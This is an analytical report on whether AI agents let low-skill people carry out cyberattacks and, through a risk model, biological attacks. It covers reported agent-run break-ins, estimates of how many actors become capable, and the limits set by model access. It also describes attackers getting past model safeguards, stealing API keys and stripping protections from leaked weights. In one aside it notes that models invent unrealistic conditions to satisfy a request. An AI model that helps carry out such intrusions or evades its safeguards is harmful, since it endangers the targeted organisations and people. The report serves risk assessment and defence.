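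The operator's skill is harder to judge than the headlines suggest. Some of the agents' work impressed Fagerland, and the instructions were so short that the agents must have come up with most of it. But Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) also describes 14 control panels, more than 1,100 attack projects and what looks like an automated system for supplying targets. A typical task came with a list of shops that someone or something had already screened for traffic and for whether they could take orders. An agent could have written the screening program, but somebody had to think of it. Even the number of people involved is uncertain, since Fagerland calls the operator a group and Reuters calls it a hacker. The case is strong evidence that the agents needed almost no help during the break-ins, but weak evidence that the operator had little skill.

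Among the other Cairn users, one stole a large number of credit card records and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, Arghire (2026) counts at least three separate attackers.

ARTEX has spread further. The security company Check Point looked inside criminals' ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which they run the agents. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign the agents worked on 292 targets and exchanged over 400,000 messages without further instruction after the set-up. They also made many mistakes. Sabin cites an FBI warning that some attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. CrowdStrike, another security company, watched one group target more than 200 organisations with ARTEX in 11 days.

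Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the program by early November. A month later, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427 exposed consoles, most of which had first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the program. Both figures are counts of internet addresses rather than attackers, and one operator can use many addresses, as the 14 Cairn panels show. Some consoles may also belong to professionals testing their clients' defences, since Fagerland found a considerable number of them among Cairn's users.

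### What the published cases leave out

Most of this evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. The man in the OALABS case put his files on someone else's server, and the Cairn operators left their panels open. The ransomware group Aur0ra, which used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven companies, left a server unsecured, according to Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026). CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes an agent that exposed its operator's files. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* relies on a collection of logs that AI tools leave on attackers' machines.

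Careful attackers are therefore missing from much of the record, so the known cases can greatly overstate the share of attackers who are unskilled. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers use agents, and that 1% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled leave their files exposed. Investigators would find 10 skilled attackers and 20 unskilled ones, so unskilled people would make up two-thirds of the known cases but only one in eleven of the attackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the open Cairn panels and assumed that state hackers know how to secure theirs.

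Carelessness is also an unreliable sign of low skill, because a very good hacker can forget to put a password on a control panel. If investigators mostly find careless attackers and partly judge skill by carelessness, unskilled attackers will seem common whether or not they are.

AI companies can catch careful users as well as careless ones, but they see only their own customers and miss anyone who runs an open model privately. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical.

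Failed attempts are even harder to see, because someone who points an agent at a company, fails and gives up will rarely appear in any account. The operator in the CybersecAsia case scanned more than 460 targets and broke into at least three. If there were only three, the success rate was under 1%. The Cairn operator's rate was more than ten times higher, but scanning a target takes much less effort than a sustained attempt to break in, so the two rates may not measure the same thing. Successful attacks also go unrecorded. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Sabin that some companies that help hacking victims were turning away cases because they were too busy.

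Check Point, CrowdStrike and NorForge all sell security, so alarming reports can bring them business. AI companies have mixed motives, since a frightening case can make their model look capable but also embarrass them. These motives are a reason to trust the counts and logs in the companies' reports more than their descriptions of how serious the attacks were. The Cairn case has some independent support, because Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's own records and two smaller businesses confirmed that the hacker had got in.

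One well-documented attack is enough to show that a person with little skill can use an agent to break into companies, even if careless attackers and commercial motives affect which cases become public. But cases found this way could not show what share of attackers have little skill, even if there were a hundred of them.

A test avoids the problem because researchers see the failures as well as the successes. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical people spent up to eight hours on hacking challenges using chatbots from August 2025. AI made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two newer models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put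 no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

This is close to a direct comparison of advice with execution, but the models also improved between the two studies, so the agent can't explain the whole difference. The researchers typed the instructions themselves rather than recruiting new novices. Nobody was defending the systems, whereas a company under attack may notice and respond. Still, the result fits the OALABS logs well and doesn't depend on anyone having been careless.

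### Faster attackers or new ones

Many security specialists accept these cases and still think that AI mainly helps people who were already attacking. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this case in most detail. Most attacks by groups that use AI rely on methods they used before, which AI makes faster and cheaper. AI-written code often contains errors, and unskilled people can't recognise them. The biggest gains therefore go to mid-level groups, which know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to attack quickly and on a large scale.

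CSIS considers the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative than the Chinese spying operation. In the Mexican breach, a single capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT and directed every stage. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) supports the same view for a newer tool. It lists six known groups that had used ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows".

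CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", but the campaigns of autumn 2026 have made that description outdated. Its claim that attackers in the middle of the skill range gain most has held up better, since the Cairn operator could easily be one of them.

The argument is weaker where it moves from "no new methods" to "no new attackers", because an old method can be new to the person using it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News in *What is ARTEX* (2026) that the tools had found no new kinds of flaw, and that people who once had the intent to hack but not the ability now need only the intent. These statements are compatible, but the second goes too far, because an attacker also needs a model to run and a target within reach.

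Microsoft's list also has a selection problem, but in the opposite direction. A company that tracks known groups will recognise them when they pick up a new tool, but it has no record by which to recognise a newcomer. Such lists will therefore tend to show established attackers getting faster, even if many new ones have appeared.

North Korea's remote workers can be seen as an existing attacker that AI has sped up or as new attackers that AI has created, depending on whether the state or each worker counts as the attacker. CSIS treats them as an existing operation that AI has made more efficient, with one person holding three or four jobs at once. Anthropic emphasises that the individual workers could not have done even one such job without help. Halstead and Righetti's method counts a state as a single actor, so it would miss these new attackers.

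*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, raises a different objection. It argues that AI changes the economics of an attack but not what any attacker, new or old, needs to carry it out. If a company's network gives an outsider no route to a machine, a better model doesn't create one. Most attempts will still fail, but attackers can now repeat them with little effort. This fits the Cairn campaign, which targeted public websites and succeeded at about one in twelve.

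TrustedSec also describes a case where expertise mattered. A security researcher used AI agents to find a serious flaw in WordPress, one of the most widely used website programs. He told them to assume a typical installation, because he knew that models will otherwise satisfy a request by inventing conditions that no real attacker would encounter. TrustedSec warns that another person could use the same model on the same code and find nothing. Agents may help experts more than novices, even if they bring novices up to a useful level.

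An established attacker took the largest sums reported in these cases. CSIS says North Korean operations that used AI took about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and it attributes their success to adding AI to methods the operators already knew well.

The Cairn operator, by contrast, broke into more than 100 companies' sites in about three weeks for $5,000, with no confirmed losses close to that scale. A state's takings over a year can't be compared directly with one operator's over three weeks, but the number of break-ins is still a poor guide to the harm they do. If most losses come from a few patient, well-organised operations, novices with agents could multiply the number of break-ins while adding much less to the total damage.

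### Which parts of skill the agents replaced

The agents replaced technical knowledge and the ability to apply it. In the OALABS logs, Claude identified a flaw in a system and wrote the code to exploit it for someone who apparently could do neither. The agents also replaced patience, which people rarely list as a skill. Few human hackers would spend 23 hours on an ordinary online shop.

In September 2025 the Chinese group still had people checking Claude's claims for errors, but a year later agents running in Cairn and ARTEX recovered from many failures by themselves. Better technology explains part of the difference, but the kind of attack matters too. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to know whether a reported password really works, while someone with 1,200 targets can accept losing a few to an agent's mistakes.

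People still played a large part in choosing targets. The Chinese group picked its targets itself, and the extortionist supplied rules for ranking victims. The Cairn operator seems to have automated the screening, but the agents received a list of shops that already met someone's criteria.

Agents can help to hide malicious software, as Claude did for the extortionist in 2025, but they did much less to hide the people using them. In the OALABS case, the conversations with the agent helped to identify the attacker. Hultquist expects autonomous attacks to be easier to detect because they cause so much suspicious activity, although a thief may not care about detection if the theft is over before anyone reacts. Known incidents are an especially poor guide to how well agents help attackers hide, because attackers who hide successfully don't appear among them.

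The evidence is weakest on whether unskilled attackers made money. Claude could price a ransom and write the demand, and it gave the man in the OALABS case estimates of what his stolen data was worth, but no published log shows an unskilled attacker collecting the money. The ransomware seller may have come closest, by selling the tools to other criminals and leaving them to deal with the victims.

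## How many people could carry out an attack

Risk modellers estimate the number of capable actors, meaning people or groups who would have a stated probability of success if they tried to attack a company with stated tools, time and money. This number can't be worked out from the break-ins of 2025 and 2026, because most people who could now attack a company have never tried.

### Counting people who have never tried

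The usual method splits a population into groups of roughly similar ability. The modeller multiplies the size of each group, n, by the share of its members who would succeed, s, and adds up the results:

Capable actors = n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂ + n₃ × s₃ + …

A large group can contain more capable attackers than a small one, even if a much smaller share of its members would succeed. If 80% of 1,000 specialists would succeed, that makes 800 capable attackers. If only one in a thousand of 10 million untrained people would succeed, that makes 10,000.

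The result depends heavily on what "would succeed" means. One method counts everyone whose chance of success is at least 50%. Another adds up everyone's chances, which gives the expected number of successes if each person tried once. The table applies both methods to an invented population of 1,000 specialists, 100,000 people with some training and 10 million beginners, assuming everyone in a group has the same chance.

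| Help available | Specialist's chance | Trained person's chance | Beginner's chance | People with at least a 50% chance | Expected successes if everyone tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20,600 |
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 5% | 1,000 | 540,800 |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 30% | 101,000 | 3,060,900 |
| Model C | 90% | 80% | 55% | 10,101,000 | 5,580,900 |

Model A makes beginners 50 times as likely to succeed, but the number of people with at least a 50% chance of success stays the same because nobody new reaches that threshold. That number grows about a hundredfold with model B, when the trained group reaches 50%, and about a hundredfold again with model C, when beginners do. The expected number of successes rises 26-fold with model A but less than twofold from B to C.

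People in real groups differ in ability, so the number who could carry out an attack would rise steeply over a range of model capability instead of jumping at a single point. But a company that checks each new model against one fixed threshold could still see little change for several generations and then a very large one.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by GovAI, counts the people who could deliberately start an epidemic, alone or in a group of up to five, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The study compares a baseline with a future in which AI coaches people through the work.

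Righetti defines that scenario by two test results. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, attack plans written by graduates using AI score an average of 7 out of 9 from a panel of security specialists. Teams with only internet access scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The scenario does not account for safeguards that companies might add in response.

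The model multiplies six numbers, four of which differ between groups. The table gives the rounded values from Righetti's summary, with an arrow where coaching changes a value.

| Quantity | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who would succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
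| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The other two numbers are the same for everyone. An attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

The summary labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but it must be a success rate. Righetti calls it a success rate in the paper's derivation. Also, if it were a failure rate, trained biologists would get caught twice as often as novices, which is the opposite of what Righetti argues.

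The first row already includes a limit on resources. Righetti starts from US degree statistics, scales them up to the world, and keeps only people who could afford equipment costing roughly $10,000 to $100,000. That is between 30% and 60% of people, depending on education. AI might make an attempt cheaper, which would enlarge every group, but Righetti mentions this possibility without modeling it.

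Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even someone with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. The chance of success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti drew on a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year.

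By those figures, 160,000 of the 20 million graduates could do the laboratory work if they all kept going for three months, and 1.4 million could if they all kept going for a year. Righetti's 1% is near the bottom of the range because most would-be attackers give up early. Of those who put in a month, an estimated 32% would still be going after three months and 8% after a year.

Estimates also depend on who counts as an expert. Righetti counts about 3,000 new American PhDs a year as relevant experts, whereas the biologist Kevin Esvelt had counted a little over 500. Esvelt apparently included only people who already had all the skills. Righetti also included people who could learn them fairly easily, and gave this larger group a lower success rate to compensate. Modellers who count different numbers of experts can therefore still reach the same estimate of how many are capable.

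Without coaching, the simulation gives 89,000 capable actors, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. The chance of an epidemic from a lone attack is 0.15% a year. With coaching, the number of capable actors rises to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0% (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are averages over many years with no such epidemic and a rare year with a very deadly one.

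Active Site's laboratory study is the closest thing so far to the trial in Righetti's scenario, and it found that AI did not raise the share of novices who finished all the core tasks. Mid-2025 models appear to have been well short of adding 10 percentage points, although the study used different tasks and gave participants eight weeks instead of three months.

That study also casts some doubt on Righetti's baseline of 1%. If 6.6% of science graduates could already succeed, the same share as among the novices without AI, a gain of 10 percentage points would multiply their number by 2.5. Starting from 1%, the same gain multiplies it by 11. The study doesn't directly measure Righetti's baseline, partly because its participants earned wages for staying.

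### Why attempts grow more slowly than capable people

In Righetti's results, the number of capable actors grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold. The next table shows where the difference comes from. It is a recalculation from the rounded values in the summary, not a result that Righetti published. "Attempts" means attempts by capable people per thousand years.

| Group | Capable people, baseline | Capable people, coached | Attempts, baseline | Attempts, coached, same willingness | Attempts, coached, greater willingness |
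|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 20,100 | 40,200 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 66,000 | 726,000 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Everyone else | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Total | 152,100 | 1,426,200 | 8.7 | 40.4 | 68.8 |
| Increase over baseline | | 9.4 times | | 4.7 times | 7.9 times |

At baseline, PhDs are 13% of the people capable of an attack but make about 70% of the attempts, because Righetti assumes they are 10 to 30 times more likely than the others to try. Coaching mostly adds people from the groups that rarely try. If each group stays as willing as before, the average attempt rate among capable people falls by half, from 0.057 to 0.028 per million, so attempts rise only 4.7-fold when the number of capable people rises 9.4-fold.

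The 7.9-fold figure uses the higher attempt rates that Righetti chose for the coached scenario, on the grounds that more people will try something once they know AI has made it much easier. This is plausible, but the evidence behind all the attempt rates is thin, and switching between two defensible assumptions about people's willingness to try changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

The slower growth in attempts depends on the assumption that people trained in biology think of biological attacks more readily and expect to succeed. If an agent made a crime possible for people who were more inclined to commit it than the existing experts, attempts would grow faster than the number of capable people.

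The totals in the table are well above the published 89,000 and 981,000. The published figures are medians of simulated draws from wide, lopsided ranges, and multiplying one typical value from each range does not give the median. Rounding also contributes to the difference. In the section where the paper derives its parameters, success outside the laboratory is 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups, and laboratory success for "everyone else" is 0.05%, half the figure in the summary.

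With those values, the number of capable people rises from about 98,000 to 1.13 million, which is much closer to the published medians. The three increases become 11.6, 4.4 and 7.4 times. The exact ratios are therefore not very reliable, but the number of attempts grows more slowly than the number of capable people with either set of values.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. The median specialist expected coaching to raise the number of capable actors less than fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%. Their baseline is similar to Righetti's, but they had read the draft first, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Reviewers also thought the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic depends on who carries it out, whereas Righetti used 20% for everyone. If attacks by newcomers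 are less likely to spread, the risk of an epidemic would rise proportionally less than the number of attempts.

Capability and willingness amplify each other's effect on expected deaths. When Righetti raised only science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their attempt rate was raised, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both rates together put the figure above 100,000. Even an accurate count of capable people would therefore leave a very wide range of possible harm.

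The count also leaves out how much damage each attacker can do. In a further scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find more dangerous viruses. The number of capable actors stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### If AI did the work instead of coaching

Righetti's scenario is about information uplift. The paper mentions agents that automate some research tasks as one way a coach might improve, but it has no scenario in which AI carries out the whole attack. Execution uplift would probably change several of the six numbers by different amounts.

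Laboratory success would change the most, because the groups would become more alike. In an extreme case, a system would give everyone the 40% laboratory success rate of a coached PhD. If the other summary values stayed at their baseline, about 29 million people would be capable, 191 times as many as before. Nine in ten of them would come from "everyone else", the group with the least training. Attempts would rise less, by a factor of about 41, because that group is also the least inclined to try.

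This is a calculation about the formula, not a forecast. A system that did manual laboratory work would need physical equipment to control, so the number of people with access to such equipment might be a much tighter limit than the number with a suitable education.

An agent that does the work would also save attackers effort. By Righetti's estimates, cutting a project from a year to three months would raise the share of would-be attackers who persist to the end from 8% to 32%, even if none of them became more skilled. This may be one of the larger differences between a coach and an agent, because good advice can shorten a project but the person still has to do the work.

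AI help could raise or lower the rate of success outside the laboratory. Righetti left this rate unchanged in the coached scenario because two effects roughly cancel out. AI helps people plan, but those who get through the laboratory stage only with its help are less able on average than those who would have managed alone. Someone who masters a hard technique unaided is probably also careful and persistent, which helps with everything else.

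If an agent did all the laboratory work, completing that stage would not show that the attacker had either quality. The success rate for tasks outside the laboratory might then fall towards the roughly 20% that Righetti estimates for novices in general, unless AI did those tasks too.

Education would also become a poor way to group people if AI agents did the work. Righetti notes that people could be grouped by wealth or drive instead, but chose education because most of the literature and data concern expertise. That choice makes sense when AI acts as a coach, because the people it helps differ in how much they can already do.

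### Nine models of cyberattacks

Agents already carry out cyberattacks, so the difference between coaching and execution is less hypothetical for cyberattacks than for other kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues applied their four factors (actors, attempts, chance of success and damage) in nine models, each covering one type of attack by one class of attacker. The table shows how each model's estimate of yearly harm changes when attackers use the best AI of autumn 2025.

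| Attacker | Attack | Target | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized firms | Largest rise |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Small and medium-sized organisations | Rise |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| OC3 | Flooding online services with traffic | Banks, shops and internet companies | Rise |
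| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies | Fall |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity supplier | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Major electricity supplier | Rise |
| OC5 | Espionage | Large defence contractor | Fall |

The "number of actors" here counts only people who would actually attempt the attack, so it combines ability and willingness, which Righetti treats separately. The researchers also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, which removes access to a model as a limit.

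Murray and colleagues calculate volume uplift as a ratio:

Volume uplift = (actors with AI × attempts per actor with AI) ÷ (actors without AI × attempts per actor without AI)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 groups each attack ten times a year without AI, and that 300 groups each attack 20 times a year with it. Attacks rise from 2,000 to 6,000 a year, a volume uplift of three. The uplift would be the same if the original 200 groups attacked 30 times each, or if 600 groups attacked ten times each. Finding out whether AI has created new attackers or made existing ones more active therefore requires measuring the number of groups and the attacks per group separately.

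The researchers divide the total change among the factors on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. In the invented example, the number of actors rises 1.5 times and the attempts per actor double, so the extra actors account for 37% of the growth and the extra attempts for 63%.

No factor was the main driver across the nine models. The number of actors could matter a lot in one model and hardly at all in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, and the reasons given included a shortage of infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police. This is some evidence against both the idea that AI mainly adds attackers and the idea that it mainly lets existing ones attack more often.

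The evidence is weaker than the number of models might suggest, because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight models, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different professional profiles, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

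The ransomware model has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. If the human experts were more accurate, the other eight models, which rely on simulated experts, probably underestimate how many new attackers AI adds.

The two falls in the table also come partly from the method. The simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 might mislead very skilled attackers and slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline had. If the baseline includes a small chance of a very high value and the new estimate doesn't, the average drops even when the typical value stays the same.

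The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as they considered more capable AI. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a headcount has no upper limit. But estimates of how many people AI will turn into attackers are still among the least reliable numbers in these models.

The ranges from Righetti's reviewers covered about a factor of ten for the number of capable actors, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for deaths. Universities publish how many biologists they train, which limits how much estimates of the number of capable people can vary, but there is no similar count of criminals.

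The workshop discussion helps explain the disagreement. The baseline for ransomware was about 200 groups of the OC3 class. Some experts argued that AI would not add many, because the hardest part of joining the trade isn't technical. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had asked its partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, and victims are less likely to take a threat from an unknown group seriously. Others thought newcomers could work without joining an established operation, especially in places where the law is weak.

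Another suggestion was that more of the existing 200 groups would start targeting small companies. The number of actors in this model would then rise even if nobody new became a criminal, so adding the increases across scenarios could count the same people twice.

### Do novices gain most?

In Righetti's figures, whether AI helps novices most depends on how the gain is measured. Coaching multiplies a science graduate's chance of success in the laboratory by 11 and a PhD's by only two, but the PhD gains 20 percentage points and the graduate ten. "Everyone else" gains less than one point per person, yet that group is so large that it adds about 594,000 capable people, compared with 20,100 from the PhDs.

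These figures are Righetti's assumptions, so they cannot confirm the claim. The study also focuses on lone attackers, partly because they are among the least capable today and so have the most to gain from AI.

In the cyber models, 2025 AI most increased the harm done by the least skilled attackers, mainly because it could already write personalised phishing emails and gather information about victims. Beyond that, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped the least or the most skilled attackers more. An attacker's level may be a poor guide to how AI changes the harm they do. For example, the two ransomware models involve the same class of attacker using the same general method, but the estimated harm rises for small companies and falls for large ones.

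A fair test would compare attackers of different skill attempting the same attack on the same target. The nine models can't be used for this comparison, because the attack almost always changes along with the attacker. The results for OC1 phishing and OC5 espionage, for example, may reflect how much AI helps with each type of attack, regardless of the attacker's skill. The models also assume that defenders do not adapt, although a bank might respond faster to large amounts of amateur phishing than a small utility would to an attack by a state.

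A more serious problem for the claim about novices is that Murray and colleagues left out attacks they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists going after critical infrastructure. They had good reason to, since the number of such attackers at baseline is about zero and no ratio can describe growth from zero. They acknowledge that estimating how many such attackers would appear once AI made the attack possible is a different kind of problem. But the claim is about people who start doing what they could not do before, and a method that measures multiples of existing activity will miss them.

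## Access, money and time as the remaining limits

Someone who uses an agent for the technical work of attacking a company still needs a capable model that won't refuse the job, the money to run it, and a target worth the expense. A thief also needs a way to get paid, and a biological attack needs materials and somebody to handle them. Some of these limits will probably last much longer than others.

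### Getting hold of a capable model

In late 2026 the companies with the strongest models don't offer everyone the same product. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Anthropic introduced this split in June, a weaker model answered Fable users' questions on risky topics. Only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

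OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A model is "critical" if it can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for finding and fixing such flaws, which security teams apply for through a programme called Daybreak. The company also blocks some requests and monitors use (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). An attacker with an ordinary account therefore has to get requests past the blocks and finish before anyone notices.

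These restrictions block much of what the models can do. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In Anthropic's own tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, cited by Halstead and Righetti, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working attack code twice in several hundred attempts, and the first version of Mythos did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti thought an unrestricted model at Mythos's level might well reach their danger threshold, the point at which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop the most powerful kind of exploit. They thought AI had not yet reached it because nobody had released such a model to the public.

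The restrictions seem to have held so far. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved its weaker models, and investigators found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Perhaps the safeguards worked, but Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, and a skilled attacker could have escaped notice. The weaker models were also good enough for some very large thefts.

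Attackers who lack an account, or don't want one in their own name, often steal access to someone else's. Software connects to a paid AI model with an API key, a code that works like a password. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's keys, and a criminal group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. A thief can sell a key or use it to run attacks that are billed to the owner and appear to come from them.

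The most restricted models have been harder to reach. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

Anthropic concludes that intent is now the main difference between state groups and smaller criminals, because both have the same advanced capabilities. But the amount of work people put into stealing access suggests that not everyone has it, although stolen keys also save money and hide the user's identity.

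### How long restrictions last

Nobody needs an account to use an open-weight model, which users download and run on computers they control.

Developers can try to remove dangerous abilities from a model before they publish it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reduction was modest. Raj's *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws fell from 90.5% to 81%. Someone who downloads the model might be able to train the lost ability back in, though that takes skill.

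Open models are not far behind closed ones on general coding. On a test of agents doing realistic programming tasks, Moonshot's Kimi blog reports scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. At the start of September, OpenAI announced that Astra was coming, and Moonshot promised to publish its model's weights by 4 November. On this one measure, the lag was about two months at most. It is probably longer for hacking, since Moonshot held back its model's hacking ability and the three scores don't include Mythos.

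A model of this size is also hard to run. K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. Home computers have far less than that, so most attackers who could get the model would still have to pay to rent servers or to use a copy that someone else runs.

Restricting the best models keeps any particular ability from attackers only until open models catch up. If open models trail by six months, attackers can do in July whatever the restricted models could do in January, and they stay six months behind as both kinds of model improve. The delay still helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the new models can find. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The delay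 hardly matters for poorly defended targets, because attackers already have models that can break into them.

Halstead and Righetti asked the experts and superforecasters in their worm survey how much restrictions would help if AI reached the danger bar. They started from the worst case, in which a developer publishes the weights with no safeguards. In that case, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Each figure was at least three times that group's estimate for a world without further AI progress.

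The survey compared this with two more cautious policies. Under the first, the developer keeps the weights private and the model refuses to find flaws or write exploits. Under the second, the public gets that safeguarded version for four months, while four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers use the model without refusals. The developer then publishes the unrestricted weights.

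The median respondent in each group expected either policy to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected very little effect. Many doubted that four months was long enough, because defenders have a huge amount of software to protect and may not know which flaws to fix first. Some thought publishing the weights afterwards would cancel most of the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model for years.

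Respondents also had mixed opinions of the safeguards, but generally expected them to work best against individual hackers and worst against sophisticated groups, which could get round them. Safeguards may therefore make skill matter again, because getting past them takes skill. But one capable group could do this on behalf of many others. Respondents worried that such a group would steal a model's weights, remove the protections and sell powerful exploits as a service, in which case an unskilled attacker would need only enough money to buy them.

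These are all guesses from a small survey that predates Mythos. The four-month policy is still a fairly realistic test, since a competitor's open model could end a head start much as a planned release would.

### A discovery kept secret

Access can also mean access to a discovery. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their separate tests of unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security relies. Because the flaws are mathematical, they were there all along. Cryptographers come to trust a system by repeatedly trying to break it, so many skilled people had presumably looked for such weaknesses before.

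The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They have also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A mediocre mathematician with access to these models may now be better placed to break that cryptography than a brilliant one without it.

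Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect the secret to last. They point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too, and they have moved up their own systems' switch to newer cryptographic standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The announcement might even help other researchers find the secret sooner, because they now know there is something to find.

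A leak would immediately end the limit that comes from restricted access to hacking tools. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools that it had taken from the US National Security Agency. Developing them had required rare expertise, but now anyone could copy the files. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, by Halstead and Righetti's estimates.

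### Which targets are worth the cost

An attacker who wants money has to consider what an attempt costs as well as whether it might work. If p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt, then:

Expected profit per target = p × G − c

An attack is profitable on average when the gain from a success is larger than the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In an invented example, a skilled hacker spends $1,500 worth of time on each company and succeeds one time in ten. An agent costs $10 per company and succeeds one time in twenty.

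| Type of company | Number of companies | Gain from a success | Expected profit per target, skilled hacker | Expected profit per target, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | $50,000 | $3,500 | $2,490 |
| Medium | 10,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 | $240 |
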